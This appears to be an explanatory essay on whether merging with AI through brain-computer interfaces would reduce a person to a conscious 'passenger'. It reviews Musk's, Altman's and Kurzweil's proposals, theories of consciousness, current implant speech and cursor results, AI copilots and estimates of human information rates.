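# Merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces: would the conscious human become a passenger?

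## What is the proposal to merge with AI, and what is the worry about the conscious person?

Merging with AI is the idea that people should connect their brains to artificial intelligence closely and lastingly enough that the two work as one mind. The connection would run through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, sends signals into the brain by stimulating it, or does both. Elon Musk, who started the implant company Neuralink, has argued since 2017 that people will need to merge with AI to keep up with machines far more intelligent than they are. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI scientist Ray Kurzweil support versions of the idea.

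One objection, the passenger claim, grants that the technology might work. If most of the joined system's thinking ran in the machine, outside anything the person experiences, the person would stay awake and aware, and might even feel in charge, but would have little influence over what the system did. Judging this claim requires separating three things that arguments about merger often confuse: how fast the connection is, who decides, and what anyone experiences. A faster link might leave the person deciding more or less, and we could not tell from either result what the person feels.

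### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A device reads from the brain by picking up the electrical pulses of neurons, the brain's signalling cells, usually through electrodes placed close to them. Software called a decoder then turns the pattern of pulses into a cursor movement, a word or the closing of a robotic hand. An implant's position limits what it can do. As Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026) explains, a paralysed person who wants to move a cursor needs electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, while someone who has lost speech to the nerve disease ALS needs them in the speech area. Electrodes right against the neurons get the cleanest signal, but the risk of damage rises the deeper they go, and scar tissue weakens the signal over time.

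A device can also write to the brain by stimulating neurons so that the person perceives something that did not come through the senses. Neuralink's main example is Blindsight, which Musk described to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, in *Transcript for Elon Musk*. It would stimulate neurons in the visual cortex so that people who have lost both eyes or the optic nerve could see, at low resolution at first.

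The merger that supporters picture requires an interface that can both read from the brain and write to it. If the interface could only read, an AI could act on the person's brain activity, but the person would have to learn the result by looking at a screen or listening.

### Musk's argument from the slow channel

Musk first made the case for merging with AI at length in 2017, in interviews with the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. He describes the mind as having layers. The limbic system, an old part of the brain, supplies hunger, fear and lust, and the cortex thinks and plans. Phones and computers, he says, already form a "tertiary layer" on top. An interface would bring that layer inside the head, where Musk expects it to feel like part of the self. Urban points out that people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and in the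 same way, someone whose AI had just solved a problem would say "I got it".

By 2024, Musk was putting average human output at less than one bit per second, on the grounds that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody speaks or types 86,400 tokens (word-sized pieces of language) in a day. This calculation treats a token as a single bit and needs checking. Speech is faster than the daily average but inefficient, because the speaker has to model the listener's state of mind, compress a concept into a few syllables, and hope that the listener unpacks them into something similar. An AI could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, so Musk told Fridman that, for the AI, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Even a well-meaning AI would have little information to go on, like someone who sincerely wants to make a houseplant happy. Musk's remedy is a faster connection,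 above all for human output, and he thinks the output rate could rise by three to six orders of magnitude, maybe more.

Even a millionfold increase, the upper end of that range, would only raise a person's output from one bit per second to one megabit per second, which is still a million times slower than a terabit per second. Urban had pointed out in 2017 that a vast difference in thinking speed would also remain, whatever the interface did. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem and called it "directionally correct". He similarly told Fridman that Neuralink "may help with AI safety" but was no panacea. He also acknowledged that the narrow channel has a benefit, because it forces people to pick out what matters most, and he expects a faster one to make them wordier.

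In the interviews with Wait But Why, Musk argued that a faster link would make AI safer by making it part of the person. If the link is too slow, the AI "is just going to go by itself", and the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. If the link is tight enough, the AI stops being "other". It would then relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. In Musk's account, the cortex is much the smarter of the two and spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. Billions of separate human-AI pairs would also make decisions about the future together, so that no small group could monopolise the technology. The alternative he offered to merging was life as something like a house cat, which he called a good outcome. He was gloomier a year later. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, drawn from a 2018 television interview, he compares humanity's possible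 future to that of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small corners of the world and in zoos.

The proposal depends mostly on the step from "fast" to "part of you", which is also the step with the least argument behind it. A faster link would give an AI better information about what a person wants, but would not by itself give the AI any reason to act on that information. Two rival firms can share a very fast data line and remain rivals. Musk would presumably answer that the right sort of connection changes whose goals the AI has, but that would depend on how engineers build and train the AI, and more bandwidth alone would not bring it about.

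At Neuralink's public launch in July 2019, Elon Musk said that with a high-bandwidth interface, "We can actually go along for the ride", as quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk finally took the wraps off his new brain microchip company*. He meant this as the good outcome, in which AI doesn't leave humanity behind, but the phrase usually describes a passenger rather than the driver.

Neuralink's near-term work was medical then and still is, but Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described medicine as Musk's stepping stone towards an existential aim. He still held that aim on 28 April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. According to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, a short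 summary of The Verge's courtroom report, Musk reasoned that AI is more likely to serve humanity's interests if the human world is closely tied to it.

### Altman, Merge Labs and Kurzweil

Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that the process had already begun and did not need surgery. It could involve electrodes in the brain, or people "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He wanted a merge in order to avoid conflict. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so it is better to have a single team whose members care about each other's well-being. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative, humanity would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing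 more to do, and would fade out.

As evidence that the merge was under way, Altman wrote that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when," that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that search engines decide what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. Altman supports going further with the merge, yet he was describing people who already have less control than they suppose, even without brain implants.

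Altman is now a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, a research company publicly announced in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI was joining the seed round, and gave the company's long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Agency and experience are what people would lose if the passenger claim is right. The announcement also says that high-bandwidth interfaces will benefit from AI operating systems that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with limited and noisy signals. In this design, software would sit between the brain and its effects and infer what the person meant.

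The seed round came to $252 million, according to Core Memory. Merge Labs wants to replace electrodes, which pick up only nearby neurons and reach a few millimetres down at most, with ultrasound, which can image many centimetres into the brain. Added proteins would make the neurons' activity easier for the ultrasound to detect. Most of this technology is not yet ready for use in a medical device. For instance, no current gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough through an adult brain. The company plans to run medical trials first and pursue mass use later. Alex Blania, another co-founder, has a different motive from Musk and Altman. He thinks such a device is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people in all areas) because it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world.

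Kurzweil, who has predicted a fusion of human and machine intelligence for decades, joined the neurotechnology firm Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He thinks external devices slow people's access to AI. Subsense's method is to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, then use magnetic coils in a cap to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The work is still preclinical, with some experiments on mice, and the cap on show was a non-working mock-up.

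### Keeping up, staying safe, avoiding conflict

These people share a word, but they are promising different things, and a merger could deliver one without the others.

Musk's fear that AI will leave the species behind and Kurzweil's impatience with the phone are both about keeping up in ability. A person joined to an AI would keep up if they could do whatever the AI could do alone, even if they contributed little themselves. In the same way, a weak chess player who relays the moves of a strong program plays at the program's level without getting better at chess.

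The safety claim Musk made in court has a stricter requirement, that human will govern what the AI does across many people, so it fails if the humans are only passengers. A merger that produced very capable passengers would have all the dangers of powerful AI and would also give it a route into people's heads.

Altman hopes a merger would avoid conflict between species, since humans and AI would have less reason to fight if they became one team. But a merger could bring peace whether the humans set the team's goals, the AI set them, or neither side could any longer tell whose goals they were. Altman also wants every member of the team to care about the others. That would rule out the worst outcomes, but it is a condition the merger would have to meet, and joining the two sides would not by itself create it.

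### Two senses of "conscious"

The claim that a person would become a conscious passenger needs a definition of "conscious". In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, an abridged version of a 1995 paper, the philosopher Ned Block argues that the word covers at least two things and that confusing them leads to bad reasoning.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as the throb of a stubbed toe. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he can't define the term without circularity and can only point to examples. Access consciousness is information being available for report, reasoning and the control of action. For example, someone who remembers that the shop shuts at six can say so, work out that twenty minutes are left, and reach for a coat. They can use the memory in these ways whether or not having it feels like anything in particular.

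In ordinary life the two kinds of consciousness usually occur together and affect each other. In Block's example, paying attention to the feel of a shirt on your neck brings that feeling from the background of experience to the foreground. But some information guides behaviour without being conscious in either sense. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they are often right when asked to guess whether an X or an O appeared there. Block does not count this as access consciousness, because they cannot freely use the information in reasoning and deliberate action.

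A merged person could be in any of these positions with respect to the machine. Urban imagines an advanced interface that lets someone know a fact as soon as they want to know it, without being able to tell whether it came from the cloud or from memory. The fact would be access-conscious, because the person could state it and act on it, but the search that found it would not be. An AI might also influence a choice the way an unseen X influences a guess, and then the person would have neither the experience nor the information.

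Philosophers also disagree about whether the machine's own activity could involve experience, and Block distinguishes two views. Functionalists hold that the mind is a kind of information processing and that the material does not matter. Others, including Block, suspect that biology matters.

### Adding to a brain and replacing parts of it

Musk's tertiary layer is added to a brain that stays whole. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes something more drastic in an interview with John Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* (2020). She imagines a shop in 2040 that sells brain enhancements. One gives the customer savant-level arithmetic, and another gives the calm of a Zen master. If trials go well, the shop will also sell a bundle called "Merge", which over five years would augment all of a customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud.

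Schneider sees two dangers in merging with AI. If the self depends on a working brain, someone who replaces enough of their brain with microchips will at some point die, which she calls "brain drain". And if microchips cannot support experience, each replacement could diminish or end the person's conscious life. Consciousness would then be a "design ceiling" on human enhancement, while AI systems, having no experience to protect, could keep improving.

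Replacement therefore puts the experience itself at risk, but addition does not have to. The conscious core is the part of a merged system whose activity the person experiences, and we can assume at first that it lies in the biological brain. If that brain does one unit of work and a machine beside it does ninety-nine, the experienced part falls to a hundredth of the total, but it is no smaller than before, and the person may not have lost any sensations. Musk's and Kurzweil's proposals add to the brain in this way, and the passenger claim is mainly about them.

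The line between augmenting the brain and replacing it is not perfectly clean. Schneider would be very careful about adding even one chip, for fear that it might affect consciousness, and the "Merge" bundle shows how a process that starts as augmentation can end as transfer. Repair also blurs the line. Schneider mentions Ted Berger's laboratory, which built an artificial hippocampus to replace one that can no longer form new memories, a function the patient had already lost.

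### The premises of the passenger claim

Stated in full, the claim has four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. **In a merger, the machine does most of the work.** The tests are how much of what today's interfaces achieve is already the AI's doing, and whether a wider connection would make the person's own brain think or communicate any faster.
2. **The person does not experience that work.** This depends on whether the machine's part of a merged mind would be conscious, and if so, whether the person would share in that consciousness or the machine would have a separate one.
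3. **The person's share of the decisions falls.** Here the questions are whether someone could keep pace with AI while still deciding consciously, and whether a person could direct a mind whose workings they do not experience.
4. **This is a loss.** That is partly a matter of how much human thought and action is unconscious already, and of whether the conscious part would shrink or only be outgrown. It is also a question of value: would it matter if experience were a small part of the merged mind?

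The premise about decisions does not follow from the two before it. A machine could do nearly all the work without anyone experiencing it, while the person still chose what the work was for. Musk has suggested that humans might remain the "source of will" for AI. A passenger in a taxi doesn't drive but still chooses the destination, whereas a passenger asleep on a night bus wakes up wherever the route ends. Because "passenger" describes both, it is easy to miss that the argument gives no reason to think the conscious person would be like the one asleep on the bus.

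## What can brain-computer interfaces do today, and how much of it is done by AI?

Brain-computer interfaces now let people with severe paralysis speak through a computer, type, move a cursor and steer a wheelchair. The person attempts or imagines a movement or a word, and a trained neural network infers what they intended from their brain activity. How much the AI adds beyond that depends on the task. It can add almost nothing when someone picks a square from a large, featureless grid, because every square is equally likely. It adds a good deal to a spoken sentence, and more when a robotic arm has to find and pick up a block.

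### From attempted speech to a synthetic voice

Suppose a woman with ALS tries to say "I'd like a pear". Her motor cortex produces the commands for her lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, but her muscles can no longer carry them out clearly. So far everything, including the choice of words, comes from her.

Electrodes in the speech part of the motor cortex pick up this activity. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS in a trial at the University of California, Davis, has 256 of them implanted. Each electrode picks up the pulses, or spikes, of the neurons closest to its tip. Together they reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons that take part in speech, so the recording misses most of what the brain does to produce the sentence.

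Software then cuts the recording into 20-millisecond slices. For each slice, it counts the spikes and measures the signal strength at each electrode. These two measurements are called features. At fifty slices a second, a two-second sentence becomes about 51,000 numbers. At this stage, the software has filtered and summarised the signals without using any knowledge of language.

The decoder then uses the features to calculate how probable each of the roughly forty sounds of English is at each moment. Harrell's decoder was a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that carries information forward from one moment to the next, and the researchers kept updating it throughout the sessions, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*. To train such a network, researchers ask the participant to try to say sentences shown on a screen, so that they know which text goes with each stretch of brain activity.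 The software therefore learns the link between activity and sound from the participant's own brain activity, and would be of little use for decoding another person's.

A language model turns the likely sounds into words, and a speech synthesiser reads them out. Yehya, writing for UC Davis, says the team built the voice from recordings of Harrell made before the disease, so that it sounds like him. The text doesn't record the tone he had in mind, so in a system that goes through text, the intonation comes from the synthesiser.

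### How the language model fills in and changes words

The sounds *p* and *b* both begin with closed lips, and a decoder can easily confuse them. Suppose the recorded activity fits "I'd like a bear" slightly better than "I'd like a pear", by 60 to 40. The language model, trained on a large body of text to estimate which words are likely to follow others, gives "pear" twenty times the probability of "bear" in that sentence. In simplified form, the software multiplies the two numbers for each candidate, giving 0.4 × 20 = 8 for "pear" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "bear". It therefore chooses "pear", by about thirteen to one, even though the brain signal slightly favored "bear".

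If the woman was hungry, the model has corrected a mistake. But if she was in a toy shop and did want the bear, the system has wrongly asked for fruit in a voice like hers, in a sentence so fluent that no listener would suspect an error. The language model alone chooses between words that sound the same, such as "pear" and "pair", because the decoder has already reduced the brain activity to sounds.

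These corrections make the output more accurate for people who say expected things than for people who make puns, use rare names or change the subject. When the system makes a mistake, it tends to replace what the person meant with what most people would have said. Showing the text on a screen gives the user a chance to catch this. This check is a form of authorisation, in which the user recognises a decoded state and confirms it as something they mean to say or do.

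The accuracy of a brain-to-text implant depends heavily on which words its software treats as possible or likely. Freethink's *New brain implant breaks record for turning thoughts into text* reports that a Stanford implant in 2023 got 9.1% of words wrong when the software could choose among only 50 words, and 23.8% wrong when it could choose among 125,000. The participant was doing the same thing in both cases. If all words were equally likely, picking one of 50 would take 5.6 bits of information and picking one of 125,000 would take 16.9, so with the short list the brain signal has to supply only a third as much information. A good language model gives some of the same help without excluding any words, because it makes most of the 125,000 very unlikely at each point in a sentence.

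A speech implant can therefore also improve without any change to the brain or the electrodes. *A Lost Voice Regained* points out that replacing the language models in Harrell's system with newer ones could raise its accuracy further.

Newer designs make it harder to separate the speaker's contribution from the language model's. Usually, an engineer can inspect the predicted sounds before the language model processes them and see which words it changed. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* instead presents a single network that turns neural activity into whole sentences. Its first stage learned to fill in hidden parts of the signal in 367 hours of recordings from humans and monkeys. Training all the stages together can improve accuracy because each stage adapts to the others. But it leaves no intermediate list of sounds to inspect, so it is difficult to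 tell whether a particular word came from the speaker or from patterns of English the network had learned.

### Measuring cursor control

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. The participant sees a grid of targets, one lights up, and they have to move the cursor there and select it. The standard formula is

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(correct − incorrect, 0) / time

where N is the number of targets. The logarithm says how much information a correct selection carries, and doubling the number of targets adds about one bit. The formula uses N − 1 because it treats the grid like a keyboard on which one key is reserved for deleting. A wrong selection cancels a right one for the same reason: someone who was typing would have to spend another selection on erasing it. The "max" stops the score from falling below zero.

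On a 35 by 35 grid, which has 1,225 targets, a participant who makes 50 correct and 3 incorrect selections in a minute has 47 net correct selections. Each counts for log₂(1,224), or 10.26 bits, so the rate is 10.26 × 47 / 60, or about 8 bits per second. On a grid of 36 targets, where each selection counts for only 5.13 bits, the participant would need 94 net correct selections a minute to reach the same rate.

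Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three people with paralysis scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017 with an earlier, wired implant. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached about 8 in 2024. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that he later reached 9.51 with only 15% of his electrodes still active. Practice and better software probably each account for part of that gain, which clearly did not come from more electrodes.

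The current record is 11.32 bits per second, set in 2026 by a Neuralink participant known as P15. On a grid of 1,225 targets, that would take 66 net correct selections a minute. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, according to figures Neuralink gave in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, Łysoń (2026) warns against ranking laboratories by this number because they use different tasks and ways of counting.

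The grid test is especially good for separating the person's contribution from the software's, because the lit target is random and the decoder does not know which one it is. Better software can waste less of the brain signal, but only the person can supply the information about which square to choose. The score is therefore a fair measure of the behavioural information rate, the number of bits per second that a person's choices contribute to the outcome of a task. Words per minute is not a fair measure of this rate, because the language model supplies part of every sentence.

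Paradromics, a company in Austin that makes an implant called Connexus, advertises a much higher rate of over 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company took that measurement before its human trials began, so it cannot have counted anyone's deliberate choices. The benchmark measures how much neural signal the device can pick up and transmit. Whether people could use that much capacity depends on limits in the human brain, not in the device.

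### What 50,000 hours of recordings changed

A decoder may become less accurate within days because electrodes shift slightly, individual neurons drop out of range, and the body's condition affects the signal. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating, making movements on request so the software could relearn what their neural activity meant.

Over more than two years, Neuralink had collected about 50,000 hours of participants' brain activity, most of it without labels for what the person was trying to do. It trained networks on these recordings using self-supervised learning, the approach that made large language models possible. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the model looked for patterns that stay stable across thousands of hours of one participant's recordings. It then passed a steadier version of the signal to the decoder.

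Some participants now calibrate their decoders for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Łysoń reports that some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and that in one experiment a participant could use a decoder last calibrated about 20 months earlier. Six participants set personal records with the new system, but the time saved on calibration probably matters more in daily life.

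Neuralink wants to pool many people's data into a common model of the motor cortex, so that a new user could start almost at once. So far, pooled models have not improved live use. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) offers more encouraging academic evidence. It reports that training on 2,000 hours of brain activity from more than 30 monkeys and humans helped on eight decoding tasks. But a model that does well on recorded data may still fail to help a person who is reacting to the cursor as it moves. Synchron, another implant company, has similar plans with the chipmaker Nvidia for a model that learns directly from brain recordings, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*.

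### Speech, typing and movement in late 2026

The first decoder to work for a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words, as Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* reports. Two years later, the Stanford participant produced 62 words a minute by attempting to speak, compared with about 160 in natural conversation, according to Brown University (2023). But nearly a quarter of the words were wrong, so a listener would often have had trouble following.

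Harrell's implant reduced the errors. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) describes 84 sessions over 32 weeks, with more than 248 hours of conversation. The system's accuracy settled at 97.5% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In June 2026, the UC Davis team reported in *Nature Medicine* on about two years of independent daily use. Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026) reports that Harrell had produced two million words with no researchers present and that he works full time.

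Two million words over two years is about 2,700 a day, or some 50 minutes of speech at his speed of 56 words a minute. This is the best evidence so far that a speech implant can be part of ordinary life outside the laboratory.

Neuralink's speech trial, called VOICE, is faster. On 28 October 2026 the company announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong on a 125,000-word vocabulary (covered in IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). Neuralink has not said whether the participant was copying set sentences or speaking freely, which affects how the figure compares with conversation. The company eventually wants to reach 140 words a minute. The trial plans to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate through ALS, spinal cord injury or stroke, and mainly aims to check safety over the first 12 months.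 *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes another result from the trial, a video of its third participant, Terry, speaking through the implant.

| Speech implant | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford participant, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Casey Harrell, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Casey Harrell, 2026 | 56 | about 1%, in controlled tests |
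| Neuralink participant, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

Speed alone is a poor measure of how well these systems work. The Neuralink participant's system produces 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate, so it gets more than four words wrong every minute, while Harrell's gets about one wrong every two minutes. But Harrell has had years to practise and his decoder has had years of data, so the comparison may change once Neuralink's participants have used their systems for longer.

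In September 2026 Paradromics reported that its first participant, a Michigan woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, had spoken through her implant in real time. Her first sentence in her own words, "Okay, I have a lot to say," came out without errors. The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted speech and for imagined speech, in which a person forms words internally without trying to say them. Decoding imagined speech could spare users the effort of attempting each word, but it also makes their authorisation more important, because people rehearse many things in their heads that they then decide not to say.

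People who can't use their hands can also type. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system in which two participants tried to move their paralysed fingers as if typing on a keyboard, and an AI model predicted the letters. One of them, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

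Implants can control machines too. In July 2026, Neuralink showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair forwards and backwards, turning it and adjusting the seat, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026). The company is also running a study, CONVOY, on controlling an assistive robotic arm.

All of this remains experimental in the United States. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the Food and Drug Administration cleared Neuralink in November 2026 to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, meaning one that provides the evidence for a later application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then. China had already approved an implant called NEO in March 2026. NEO helps people with spinal cord injuries to grasp by driving an air-powered glove, and its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain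 without entering the tissue. With only eight electrodes, it collects far less information than Neuralink's device, but opening and closing a hand does not require much.

### When the AI carries out part of the action

In a speech implant, the AI helps work out what the person is saying. Under shared control, an AI system infers the user's goal and carries out part of the action itself. Neuralink's new "teleporting" cursor is a mild example. The user still selects the target, but the software identifies it from brain activity and moves the cursor straight to it, so the user has no influence over the path.

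In 2025, Lee, Lee, Mishra and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested a stronger version in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Participants needed no surgery because they wore a cap of electrodes that records through the scalp, but the skull blurs the signal so much that steering with it alone is hard. Three of the four participants had no movement impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

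In one task, participants moved a cursor to targets arranged around the centre of a screen and held it on each one for half a second. A decoder estimated from their brain activity which way they wanted to move the cursor. The copilot, a separate AI system, combined that estimate with the targets' positions and adjusted the movement towards the target the participant seemed to be heading for. In the other task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to assigned places on a table. The copilot used a camera to find the blocks, inferred which one the participant wanted, and helped the arm reach and grip it.

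With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit cursor targets at 3.9 times the rate achieved without it. Using it with the robotic arm, the same participant finished the task in about six and a half minutes, but could not complete it without the copilot.

The copilot improved performance by taking over the fine corrections and leaving the choice of target to the participant. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits of information, which even a noisy signal can deliver in a few seconds. Holding a cursor still or closing a gripper around a block requires a long series of small, accurate corrections, which the scalp signal could not supply. The copilot increased the machine's share of the work by any measure, but it also increased what the participant could do. Without it, the participant could not use the arm to move a chosen block to a chosen place.

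This is direct evidence that a machine can do more of the work without the person having less control. But the setting was narrow. The researchers had chosen the possible goals in advance, and each trial had a right answer that anyone could check the result against. If the participant had wanted to sweep the blocks onto the floor, the copilot would probably have got in the way, because it was built to recognise and complete other actions. A copilot that infers the wrong goal also does more damage the more of the action it carries out. An arm that picks up the wrong cup may spill it, which is worse than a wrongly nudged cursor that wastes a second.

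Developers are now connecting implants to AI systems with far wider scope. Neuralink has a prototype that lets a participant call up Grok, an AI agent from Musk's own company. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, describes Connexus as "the world’s most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI" and expects BCI users to query and control AI models through it. An agent can turn a ten-word request into an hour of work on a computer. The machine would then do nearly all of the work, as the passenger claim predicts, but this has little to do with the implant, since anyone could get the same work done by typing the request into a phone.

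The implant would make a difference if the software began to act on brain activity that the person hadn't intended as a request. Current systems mostly wait for an attempt to speak or move. Future systems could respond to imagined speech, or to a goal inferred before the person has settled on it, and users might then find it hard to tell their own choices from the software's good predictions. Their sense of whether an action was their own could also be mistaken.

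### Writing to the brain

Sending signals into the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. The clearest success is touch. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher and colleagues, 2021) describes a man with paralysed limbs who steered a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robot's fingers met an object, the system stimulated a second set of electrodes, in the part of his cortex that handles touch, and he felt the contact as if in his own hand. Although the sensation was very crude, it cut the median time he needed to grasp and move an object from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

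Stimulating the visual cortex produces spots of light called phosphenes. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (Fernández et al., 2021) reports on a woman who had been blind for 16 years when she was implanted with 96 electrodes. Stimulating several at once could make her see simple patterns, and she identified some letters and the edges of objects. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would build on such results. Each electrode produces only a spot, whose place in the visual field depends on where the electrode sits in the cortex, and researchers have to map the spots one by one by asking the person what they see.

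New kinds of hardware may help. In November 2026, the US patent office granted Neuralink a patent for an interface made of living neurons, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would then grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would write to them. A patent doesn't show that anyone has made the invention work in a person.

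Even with better hardware, researchers would still have to work out what to write into the brain. Touch and vision are the easy cases because neighbouring places on the skin or in the visual field mostly map to neighbouring places in the cortex. Nobody has found a comparable map for the thought that a bridge is unsafe, or for the ability to speak Portuguese. Such thoughts and abilities probably depend on connections among very large numbers of neurons, arranged differently in each person.

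Ted Berger's group, whose work on an artificial hippocampus Schneider cited, has come closest to writing a memory. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. They recorded hippocampal activity when a patient successfully stored a picture, modeled that activity, and later stimulated the hippocampus with patterns derived from the model. Memory performance improved by about 35%. The stimulation helped patients remember pictures they had seen for themselves. Nobody has yet used an interface to put a thought or a skill into a person's brain.

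## Would a wider connection make a person think or communicate faster?

A wider connection records or stimulates more neurons, at finer resolution. This can make an enormous difference for someone who can't speak or move. For everyone else the gain would probably be modest, perhaps a doubling or tripling, because people seem to make choices at a few tens of bits per second at most, whether they use their hands, their voice or neither. Musk's hope of a thousandfold gain or more depends on people thinking much faster than they can speak or type. Nobody has found such a fast stream of thought, but few experiments could have detected it.

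### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a café sells eight drinks and a customer is equally likely to order any of them. The barista could find out the order with three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list, so the order carries three bits (log₂ 8 = 3).

Suppose a regular orders tea seven days out of eight and otherwise picks one of the other seven drinks at random. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so "tea" carries only 0.19 bits, while each of the other drinks carries 5.8. On average, the regular's order carries 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 5.8, or about 0.9 bits. It takes as long to say as the new customer's, but the barista learns less than a third as much from it.

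Importance doesn't come into it. A groom's "I do" carries almost no information, since everyone in the room expected it.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024), Caltech neurobiologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister applied this measure to whole people and arrived at about 10 bits per second. They ran no new experiments. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched decades of studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for timed activities.

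Their main example is a fast typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.75 bits and the typist would produce nearly 48 bits per second. But English is very predictable. After "Happy birthd", for example, the next letter is almost certainly "a". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

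The typist's fingers may be what limits the speed. To check, Zheng and Meister used blindfold cubing, which separates looking from moving. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, then put on a blindfold and solved it, taking 12.78 seconds in all. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one requires about 65 bits. Cherry therefore took in about 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second while his hands had almost nothing to do.

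Memorising a deck of cards is somewhat faster. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits per second.

Laboratory tests of reaction time give lower figures. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist W. E. Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the options added the same amount of time. In later experiments, each doubling, which equals one bit, added about a fifth of a second, a rate of about 5 bits per second.

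| Activity | Bits per second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing among lamps and keys | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Rapid aimed arm movements | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings shown for half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

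"Ten" is therefore a round number for estimates that range from about 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are good only to within a factor of two, and at least one of their calculations looks wrong. They allow a Tetris piece 36 possible placements, which is 5.2 bits, and say that the best players place three or four pieces a second. That makes 16 to 21 bits per second, but they report about 7. These uncertainties would matter little to someone hoping for a thousandfold gain.

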